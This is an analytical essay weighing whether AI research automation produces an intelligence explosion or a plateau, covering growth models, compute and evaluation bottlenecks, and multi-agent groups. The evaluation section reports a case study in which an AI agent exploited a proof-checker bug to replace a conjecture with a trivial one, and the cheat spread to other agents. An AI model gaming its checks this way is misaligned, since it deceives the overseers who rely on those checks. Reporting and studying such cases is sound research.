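In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considers three structural obstacles to runaway improvement: human intelligence may already be close to the maximum possible, we may be unable to create intelligence greater than our own, and gains may shrink from one generation of machines to the next. He finds it implausible that our capacity to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level, but he thinks whether we can exceed that level depends on the method. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine it to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately wouldn't make it cleverer either. With machine learning, the method used to make today's AI, developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The best chess programs already beat the people who wrote them.

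The usual reply to the argument is that once an AI system is as good at AI research as the people who built it, it joins them in designing successors, which are better designers than they were. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers points out that this requires a further assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

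How far AI improves depends heavily on whether the thesis holds. Suppose the first system is 10% more intelligent than its designers. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the designers. If the gains halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the systems never get more than about 21% above them. AI would then plateau just above human level, even if it did all the design work. So the reply defeats the designer-level argument only if gains in ability don't shrink too quickly.

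Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the three obstacles, but he leans towards the thesis. He argues that small differences in design ability among people lead to large differences in what they design, giving the example of Alan Turing, who helped to create the computer, and an average person, who designs nothing of importance. This is thin evidence, since Turing also built on earlier mathematics and nobody knows how much more intelligent he was in percentage terms. Chalmers also notes that the argument depends on the scale. A series such as 10, 100, 1,000 grows tenfold at each step, but its logarithms, 1, 2, 3, grow by a smaller percentage each time.

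In a later reply to 26 commentaries, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers regretted that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought might decide the whole question. The closest was an objection from the AI researcher Drew McDermott that ever smaller increases approach a limit. Chalmers answered, correctly, that his argument stipulates a minimum increase per generation, but this leaves open whether real systems would achieve it. He also described a parody that a teacher put to him at a talk, in which people train a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at everything, including training teachers, and so start a teaching explosion. Chalmers suspected that the brain's limited capacity constrains teaching but would not constrain AI design. The parody still shows that a skill can be applied to itself without growing explosively.

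As a fallback, Chalmers appeals to speed and numbers. He argues that even near the limits of intelligence, a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years would be far beyond us. Such a being is consistent with the plateau claim, as is any gain in speed or numbers alone.

### When each advance is harder than the last

Economists have measured diminishing returns in ordinary research. Bloom and colleagues estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The easy improvements went first, and Genewein and colleagues expect the same in AI research.

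Genewein and colleagues reply that training human researchers takes years, while a developer can start more copies of an AI researcher immediately. A company could run 18 times as many copies within hours by taking computing power away from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the company could run them all at the original cost after about 15 months. They conclude that the increasing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly, though their argument covers only the thinking part of research.

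The number of artificial researchers could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily output by that figure gives 20 million artificial researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of people in research. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than current ones, and it doesn't account for copies duplicating each other's work.

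*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a similar argument from growth rates. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and the paper estimates that AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. AI's faster growth has little effect on research while AI does only a small part of the work, but it would dominate soon after the two totals became comparable.

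However, comparing an 18-fold increase over decades with one over 15 months is too favourable to AI. Research gets harder as researchers make the easier discoveries, however long that takes. A large AI workforce would use up the easy discoveries faster, so it would need to grow sooner. Economists have a formula for whether the growth in the workforce outweighs the increase in difficulty.

### A growth model

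Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a developer gets from the same chips, and let R be research effort. A standard model of research is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ.

The exponent λ describes the returns to effort, so doubling R multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder. With β = 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount every year, so the percentage growth rate falls as the total grows.

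Suppose that AI does all the research and that R grows in proportion to A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1, stays steady if it equals 1, and slows down if it is below 1. The results below assume that β = 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

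| Case | Months for each doubling | Months for five doublings | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | 46 | 183-fold |
| λ = 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 | 32-fold |
| λ = 0.7 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4, 27.6 | 95 | 13-fold |
| R stays fixed | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 372 | 6-fold |

If the ratio is below 1, progress slows but doesn't stop. With λ = 0.7, software improves 13-fold in five years, about twice as much as with a fixed research effort. But if each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, a 13-fold improvement is only about one step, and a 183-fold improvement is a little over two. How much ability each tenfold gain adds may therefore matter as much for the plateau claim as whether growth accelerates.

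In the model, falling research productivity is not enough to rule out an explosion, as the history of chips illustrates. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Thorstad reports that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is about 25 doublings. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. In the model, these figures imply a λ/β of about 6, though this is rough because the transistor and researcher figures cover somewhat different years. Research on chips got much harder, but at that ratio it would still have accelerated if every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers.

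Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, denies that machine intelligence grows nearly as fast as hardware improves. If intelligence had grown in proportion to transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. His summary cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs, where exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in performance. He therefore calls the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion scientifically implausible. Bostrom had inferred from an 18-month doubling of machine intelligence that improvement becomes easier as systems improve. According to a second *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he replies that the record suggests the opposite.

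Thorstad's evidence is strong against the idea that each generation will be proportionally more intelligent than the last. It is weaker against the model, in which more efficient software can mean more AI researchers. If each one costs half as much to run, the same budget pays for twice as many, even if each is hardly any smarter. Chan and colleagues admit that the model is less certain when progress takes the form of smarter systems, because they then have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to ability, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

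### Published estimates of λ/β

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of λ/β lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and a ratio above 1 implies that progress accelerates. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes a slowdown.

Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a first doubling of 4.5 months, their figure for current progress in training efficiency. Assuming full automation and no other bottleneck, they find that the pace of progress would be ten times today's after about 17 months. The calculated pace becomes infinite about two months later, so the formula's timing can't be taken literally. Chan and colleagues say that such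 models have been validated only on growth of a few per cent a year, and that λ/β must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

The value of λ, 1.40, is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of research by 2.6, although additional researchers often duplicate one another's work. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from it. If computing power grew more slowly, the true ratio would be lower. Other errors could make the estimated ratio too low, because most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and one brilliant researcher may achieve what any number of mediocre ones can't. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the authors who published in each subfield, which could bias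 the result in either direction.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that under steady growth the same ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The ratio is uncertain because researchers defend very different published figures for algorithmic progress, including 2.5-fold a year (for pretraining at the largest scale), 3.5-fold and 10-fold (both for the whole process of making a model). If research effort, counting both staff and chips, triples every year, which is close to the estimates collected in the paper, dividing the logarithm of each figure by the logarithm of three gives ratios of about 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1. Progress would fade at a ratio of 0.8 and accelerate sharply at 2.1.

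### Whether scarce compute cancels the gain

An AI agent with an idea for a better training method still needs chips to test it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You (2025) that in 2024 about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Additional agents would have to share the chips used for experiments, or take some of them to run on.

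How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose the two contribute equally to progress today, and a company gets 18 times as many researchers but no more computing power for experiments.

- If either can fully replace the other, research speeds up 9.5-fold, the average of 18 and 1.
- If they replace each other moderately well, it might speed up 4.2-fold, the square root of 18.
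- If every idea needs a fixed amount of experiment, it doesn't speed up at all.

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which is closest to the truth from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive, because they depended on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. If they do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an explosion.

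Better algorithms wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a company can judge a new method only with a test that uses at least 1% of the computing power of its largest training run, and it has enough computing power for experiments equal to two of those runs a year. It can then run at most 200 tests a year. More efficient algorithms would make each test more informative, but they would improve the largest run just as much, so the limit would still be 200. A million artificial researchers could choose the tests more carefully, which might help a great deal, but they couldn't run more of them.

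If small tests are enough, efficiency gains let researchers run more of them, which eases the bottleneck. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from small ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research might improve these predictions. But some methods only show their value at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains with little.

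Davidson and co-authors model research on both hardware and software, and find that the bottleneck can be overcome in theory. If both kinds of research are automated fast enough, their model produces an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will slow the rest. Hardware also adds delays that software doesn't have, because building chip factories and data centres takes years.

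Even within software, AI may help with some parts of the work much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI quickly improves one part until the neglected part limits overall progress. If training a model consists of two steps that cost the same, making one of them free only halves the cost. Some parts have limited room to improve. For example, low-level code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. Time is also a limit, since large training runs can take three months or longer.

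### Chips, power and money

Computing power could keep growing and make the missing experiments possible, but someone has to pay for it. Effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, and rising investment in hardware accounts for a factor of 2.5 of that. Five more years at that rate would multiply investment by almost 100. Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies already invest more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. Investment can't grow a hundredfold from there unless AI makes the economy, or at least the AI industry, much larger.

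Revenue from AI might help keep it improving. Cunningham and colleagues include in their model a loop in which better AI raises revenue, the revenue buys chips and data, and these produce better AI. A single company can benefit from this loop long before the effect appears in national statistics. But they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop. Power stations and suitable sites for data centres can also run short even when there is enough money. In addition, chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Genewein and colleagues warn that this waiting grows as models do, so each additional chip contributes less.

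If investment levelled off, better hardware and software would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, based on Genewein and colleagues' growth factors. It would then take about two years, instead of 15 months, before 18 times as many artificial researchers could run at the original cost, which is far from a plateau. But the software factor may depend on the others. Algorithms improved while computing power was growing quickly, and if they improved because of that growth, a shortage of money would slow progress in both.

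### The evaluation problem

An improvement loop also needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Suppose 5% of the changes that artificial researchers propose help, and the company's tests approve 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the tests approve 45 good changes and 95 bad ones, so about two thirds of the changes the company adopts are useless or harmful. With 18 times as many researchers, the company would adopt 18 times as many of both. More reliable tests would help, but they get harder to design as the systems improve.

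Genewein and colleagues see this as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Once AI outperforms people, its developers can no longer compare its answers with human solutions, or at least not quickly enough. Reward hacking is another danger. In a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to others. Even proof-checking software can therefore be unreliable. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to impose sanctions.

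Two remedies look promising. AI could write new tests as fast as it masters old ones, for example by having one system set problems for another. Or developers could judge systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which are harder to fake but give slow and noisy results. Genewein and colleagues know of no finite test of general ability beyond the human level. Efficiency gains in AI software are easier to check than most work, because a developer can measure how much computing power a model needs to reach a given score. The evaluation problem will therefore probably slow progress in general ability before it slows the software loop.

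Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which the rest of the economy needs. The loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore plateau near human level on most cognitive tasks even while its programming ability grows explosively.

### Measurements from 2026

AI already does much of the work inside the companies that build it. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and by August it was completing 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The best systems now finish AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks that take experts seconds in 2023. One automated system generated its own research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote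 a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though review at workshops can be less strict than at the main conference.

None of this measures how much faster AI is improving. If something other than programming limits research, AI could write all the code and leave the pace almost unchanged. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that success on benchmarks doesn't always raise productivity, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

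Cunningham and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement. They multiply together the return to research, the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the increase in capability that comes from better algorithms. If the product exceeds 1, AI can keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in staff or computing power. They calculate that, for this to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents were launched. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, and 15% to a fourfold increase.

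The loop is therefore at about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain acceleration by itself. It still amplifies progress from other sources. If a 1% gain leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to a further 0.36%, and so on, the total approaches 2.5%. So while companies keep adding chips and researchers, the loop makes AI improve considerably faster than those additions alone would.

Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues call the 9% a back-of-the-envelope calculation, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. They also see ample evidence that the figure has been rising. Chan and colleagues likewise say that productivity gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it. However, Chan's group cites Cunningham's for this claim and includes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, so its agreement isn't independent confirmation.

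AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending to run AI researchers. Without that data, outsiders can't calculate how fast research effort is growing. They also can't tell whether a company doubled its progress by doubling its effort or because its AI made research twice as productive.

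## Weighing the argument that intelligence grows through groups

Even if research on single AI systems slows down, AI could accomplish more every year, because a group can do things that none of its members can do alone. Building an airliner, for example, takes a large company. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas make the broadest case for this kind of progress in their 2026 essay. Their argument has the following steps.

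1. Earlier jumps in intelligence came from new social units and not from better individual brains.
2. Language models learn from the record of human communication, so what they acquire is social intelligence.
3. When training rewards models only for correct answers, they start to write reasoning that reads like a debate, which suggests that good reasoning is a social process.
4. The next jump will therefore come from richer societies of agents.
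5. Those societies will include people.

Agents make such societies practical. An agent with a hard problem can start copies of itself, give each a subtask and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck can do the same. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, with intelligence "growing like a city".

### What human history supports

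The essay's historical examples begin with primates, whose intelligence grew with the size of their social groups rather than the difficulty of their habitats. Language later let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then produced institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members.

Writing is a strong example. Human brains have changed very little in the roughly 5,000 years since people began to write, so better brains can't explain what people have achieved since then. The primate example is weaker. It comes from the "social brain hypothesis", which holds that life in larger groups favoured individuals with more capable brains. If that is right, social life made primates more intelligent, but it did so by improving individual brains.

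The AI researcher François Chollet used a similar premise in 2017 to reach the opposite conclusion. According to the summary Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet's essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* argued that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation and that brains are modules in this larger system. The system has been improving itself for a long time without an intelligence explosion. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expects intelligence to keep growing as civilisation and AI advance, but only linearly. Chollet and Evans agree that civilisation solves problems no single brain could, but disagree about what AI will change. The history of human groups therefore doesn't settle how fast groups that include AI will improve.

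Chollet also thought that people's surroundings, not their brains, currently limit their intelligence. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, disputed his essay passage by passage. Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as an almost supernatural power over the environment, and MIRI answered that this is how a human would look to a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees live in groups too, so group life alone doesn't produce a civilisation. But MIRI's other example supports Chollet, because people in 2017 could solve problems in ways that people in 1517 wouldn't have recognised as solutions, with much the same brains.

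### Debates inside a single model

The evidence that reasoning models produce internal debates comes from a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas worked on, so it isn't independent support for their essay. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave six models 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were reasoning models, and the other four were ordinary chat models, including a close relative of each reasoning model.

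Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read every chain of reasoning and counted four conversational behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting views against each other, and reconciling them. The comparison controlled for the problem and the length of the chain. R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than that of its relative, DeepSeek-V3, to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. For QwQ and its relative, the differences were 46 and 38 points.

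Gemini also divided each chain among the voices it detected. To test this ability, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It matched 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

These counts show only that debate-like text and good reasoning occur together. To look for a causal link, the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. One of its 32,768 features becomes active at words that express surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and about two thirds of its activations occur in conversation. The researchers strengthened this feature at every step while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, which involve reaching a target number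 by doing arithmetic with a few given numbers. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

| Change to the "surprise" feature | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Changing one feature doubled the model's accuracy, but there are two reasons to doubt that debate was responsible. Weakening the feature made all four conversational behaviours rarer but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. Strengthening a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about four points more than strengthening a random feature unrelated to conversation, so most of the gain must have come from something specific to surprise. A model that keeps writing "Oh!" may check its sums more often, as a careful person working alone would. The altered model did check its results nearly six more times per puzzle, but in the researchers' statistical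 analysis, checking and similar strategies account for only about a fifth of the gain. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an independent review, adds that some unknown process could be producing both the dialogue and the better reasoning.

The training experiments are better evidence. Kim and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on solutions written as dialogues and another on solutions to the same problems written as monologues. They then trained both copies on Countdown puzzles with reinforcement learning. After 40 steps, the dialogue copy solved 38% of the puzzles and the monologue copy 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. But the two Qwen copies ended up almost equally accurate, as *A closer look* points out, so dialogue sped up that model's learning without raising its final accuracy.

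Evans and colleagues overstate the result when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. The causal experiments used small models, mostly on a number puzzle, and Kim and colleagues themselves say only that the social structure might be more than a by-product.

Even a stronger result would not establish that intelligence grows through groups, because all of this debate happens inside one running copy of a model. If one copy can produce several useful points of view, there is less need for other copies. Evans and colleagues would answer that a reasoning model holds only one conversation, like a town hall meeting, while effective groups have hierarchies, specialists and many discussions at once. That is plausible, but only a comparison between groups and single systems with equal computing power can show whether these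 features make a difference.

### Kaplan's network, Drexler's services and patchwork AGI

Other researchers proposed building advanced AI out of many problem solvers before Evans and colleagues did. Craig Kaplan, who worked with the AI pioneer Herbert Simon as a graduate student in the 1980s, traces his design to the Logic Theorist, a program that Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw presented in 1956. It proved theorems from a textbook by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, and found one proof that was new to both men. People could see how the program worked because it followed explicit rules.

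Kaplan (2024), in *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence*, proposes a network in which people and AI agents work on problems together. The agents coordinate through a shared system of explicit symbols, which people can audit without understanding what goes on inside each agent. People teach the agents what they know and vote on the values that the network should follow.

Kaplan's argument doesn't establish that the network will always be more intelligent than any of its components, including better models that join it later. If the network could always recognise the best answer, it would do at least as well as its best member, but it would do better only if other members contributed something. If it can't recognise the best answer, it may do worse. His main evidence is a hedge fund that used collective intelligence and ranked in the top ten in 2018, but we can infer little about superintelligence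 from that. The white paper also promotes his company's patent-pending inventions.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI has to resemble a mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI as a growing collection of services that each perform some task. General intelligence would belong to the collection as a whole, which could include services that develop new AI. Since 2019, developers have mostly adapted a few general models to a great many jobs, so most AI services now depend on the quality of those models. This is the opposite of training a separate model for each job, which Drexler's description could easily be read as forecasting. *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a follow-up, extends the framework to language models.

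Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply a similar idea to human-level AI. They describe a "patchwork AGI", a group of agents that has general intelligence although no member does. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could organise the work, another find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth write code to analyse them. Their main argument is that the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses have reason to buy cheaper specialist models and software that sends each task to the right one.

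A single model with a search tool and a code interpreter can do all four jobs, which weakens the example. Patchwork AGI would also come before any single system reached human level, while the group claim is about progress afterwards. But Tomašev and colleagues suggest a useful test for both, which is whether groups routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects.

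### What people would do in these groups

These proposals differ most over whether people remain necessary.

| Proposal | What people do | Whether the group needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Work with agents and keep their power in check | Yes |
| Kaplan | Teach agents, solve problems and vote on values | Yes, especially at the start |
| Drexler | Use the services and do what they can't yet do | Less and less |
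| Tomašev and colleagues | Direct and check agents, or do narrow jobs for them | Not necessarily |
| Chollet | Form part of the civilisation that solves problems | Yes |

Tomašev and colleagues see a difficulty with including people. A group of agents and people can do whatever the people can do, so we may learn nothing about the agents from its success. They therefore look at who is in charge. If the agents set the goals and hire people only for specialised or physical tasks, as a company might hire a plumber, they still count the group as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

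Evans and colleagues give a political reason for keeping people involved. They argue that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, and that the founders of the United States would have agreed. This is a good reason to keep people in charge, but it doesn't show that people will improve the group's work. The claim that intelligence grows through groups requires that improvement, and experiments on human–AI groups can test for it. The numbers in the essay also make close supervision look difficult. A trillion agents would be 125 for every person on Earth, and someone working an eight-hour day could give each less than four minutes a day.

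### Cheaper copies

Genewein and colleagues argue that even if every copy of a model stays near human level, groups of copies can keep growing because developers will be able to afford more copies each year. Even with flat spending, better hardware and algorithms multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year. They round this down to 4 and assume that costs fall to a quarter each year, so a workload that costs C today would cost C/4ᵗ after t years.

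| Years from now | Cost of a workload that costs $1 billion today |
|---|---|
| 2 | $62.5 million |
| 4 | $3.9 million |
| 6 | $244,000 |
| 8 | $15,300 |
| 10 | $954 |

The number of copies a fixed budget can pay for grows by the same factor. If $1 billion paid for 10,000 human-level copies for a year, the same sum would pay for about 10.5 billion copies ten years later, more than the number of people alive. Genewein and colleagues also expect each copy to run much faster. They doubt that millions or billions of fast human-level copies could fall short of superintelligence.

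The result depends heavily on how fast costs fall. If they fell threefold a year, the workload would cost about $17,000 after ten years, and if they fell twofold, about $1 million. It would also cost about $1 million if costs fell fourfold a year for five years and then stopped falling. Studies that Genewein and colleagues cite found that the price customers pay to reach a fixed benchmark score has fallen even faster, between fivefold and thirteenfold a year since 2023. But part of that decline comes from price competition, which can't continue once companies have no profit margin left.

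The calculation also covers only work that AI can already do. The first human-level systems may need far more computing power per copy than current models. Companies may also spend much of their additional computing power on research and simulations, which would leave less for running copies.

Whether groups would keep improving also depends on why single systems had stalled, so cheap copies are a good reason to expect progress after some kinds of plateau but not others. If developers had run out of text, copies could still get cheaper, and they could collect new data by running experiments. If models couldn't form basic new concepts, as the abstraction barrier implies, every copy would have the same weakness, and a billion copies could recombine existing ideas very quickly without producing the missing concept. If money or chips were short, groups would grow more slowly too.

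Ability also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of copies. A millionfold increase in copies is about 20 doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to what a group can do, ten years of falling costs would add that amount only about 20 times. Some work also has to be done in sequence. If a tenth of a project does, no number of copies can finish the project more than ten times faster than one copy.

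### Whether copies benefit from groups as people do

According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups outperform individuals mainly because their members work in parallel and have different specialities. Copies of one AI model can also work in parallel, but whether they gain anything from diversity, even with different instructions, is an open research question. Discussion may also reinforce the errors that copies share.

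People specialise partly because they have limited time. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. He also couldn't have mastered medicine, law and engineering as well as physics in one lifetime. A language model has already read about all of these subjects, so it gains less from leaving some of them to others. Developers could still create specialists, for instance by training one copy on many lifetimes' worth of experience in a single field and then duplicating it as often as they needed.

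Copies also have advantages that no human group has had. They can share memories exactly, and one coordinator could communicate with every copy directly. Human organisations need many layers of management partly because people exchange information slowly. Evans and colleagues want to give agents digital versions of courts, markets and bureaucracies, with fixed roles that any suitable agent can fill. Such institutions may help agents from different companies deal with one another, but copies under a single coordinator may need them much less.

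The ability to copy knowledge also blurs the distinction between groups and single systems. Nobody can put everything a company's employees know into one brain, but AI developers can come closer by training the next model on what a group of agents has discovered. If that works well, progress that starts in a group soon appears in single systems, and the plateau claim becomes false.

### Collective stupidity

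In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to Evans and colleagues, the network scientist Petter Holme accepts that groups can be more intelligent than their members but thinks they can also be more stupid. He points to public debates about AI as a daily example of this stupidity, and takes the diminishing returns in science as evidence that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. He suggests that collective intelligence may have brought humanity to its present state of knowledge, but that collective stupidity now roughly cancels it out. If so, neither people nor agents that learned from them would get much further.

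A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that each member of a group contributes 100 units of work and that each pair of members loses one unit to meetings and misunderstandings. A group of n members then produces 100n − n(n − 1)/2 units. That is 3,775 units for 50 members and 5,050 for 100, but only 100 for 200 members, the same as one member working alone. If one member coordinates and the others deal only with that member, there are n − 1 pairs, and 200 members produce 19,801 units. In this example, bad organisation causes what looks like a limit on groups in general. This supports the view of Evans and colleagues that developers should put as much effort into agent institutions as into the agents themselves.

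Groups have trouble coordinating, and they can also spread mistakes and tricks, as happened with the proof-checker cheat in Paglieri and colleagues' simulated conference. A central coordinator could make this worse by passing its own errors on to everyone.

Holme doesn't claim that the two forces are in balance, and it would be quite a coincidence if they were just now. Diminishing returns in science aren't evidence of balance either, since science still makes discoveries as its productivity falls. His more convincing point is that researchers should stop relying on analogies with human society, including his own. Agents may start out as models of people, but companies will change them in whatever way pays best. He also warns against trusting predictions of breakthroughs from people with vested interests. The essay's three authors all work at Google, which develops AI agents.

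### Better agents or better organisation

The analogy with human history has another weakness. For thousands of years, people had no way to get better brains, so nearly all their progress had to come from better organisation, knowledge and tools. That history is good evidence that groups could keep improving if single AI systems stalled, but much weaker evidence about a world in which developers release a better model every few months.

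In that world, better organisation would have to compete with better models. Suppose a company spends six months building a group of agents that performs as well as the next single model will. If that model is released after six months, the company has gained nothing over waiting. It might still gain by putting the new model into the same group, as Kaplan proposes for his network. But the group may not perform better than the new model alone. A group that exists mainly to catch errors, for example, becomes less useful as its members make fewer of them.

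The group claim is about where most of the progress comes from, so even a permanent advantage for groups would not establish it. Suppose the best single system solves 20% of a set of hard problems, and a group with the same total computing power solves 30%. Five years later, the single system solves 60% and the group 70%. The group has stayed ahead throughout, but its 40-point improvement is no larger than that of single systems.

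## Measuring what a group of agents adds to a single agent

*How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, describes a research tool in which a coordinating agent plans a search and starts other agents to carry out parts of it at the same time. On Anthropic's own test questions, a group led by the model Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The group found the answers by dividing the search among its workers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

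But the group also used far more computation. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a group about 15 times as many, so a group uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic thinks groups work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. Its comparison can't separate the effect of grouping from the effect of using more tokens.

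### A fair test

A fair test gives one agent and a group the same model, the same tools and the same total computation, including what the group uses for planning, messages and checking. Testers should report time separately, because agents that work in parallel can finish sooner without using less computation.

Comparing a single agent with a group at one budget isn't enough, because the winner can change as the budget grows. METR (2026) describes a measure that would show this, the smallest expenditure that reaches a fixed target score. Suppose a single agent needs $10 to score 60% and $200 to score 80%, while a group needs $15 and $50. The single agent is cheaper for the lower target, and the group is cheaper for the higher one. If the single agent never reaches the target, the expenditure it needs has no finite value. That would be the strongest evidence for the group claim, since no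 amount of extra computation could replace the group.

### The main arrangements and their costs

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts with a vote | Each agent does the whole task, and the most common answer wins | Repeated work |
| Coordinator with workers | One agent divides the task, instructs the others and combines their results | Planning, instructions and waiting for the slowest worker |
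| Debate | Agents read and criticise one another's answers, then revise their own | Reading, which grows quickly with the size of the group |
| Market | Agents bid for tasks and earn rewards for good work | Handling bids and judging the work |

In a debate among five agents, each reads four messages per round, or 20 in total. Ten agents read 90.

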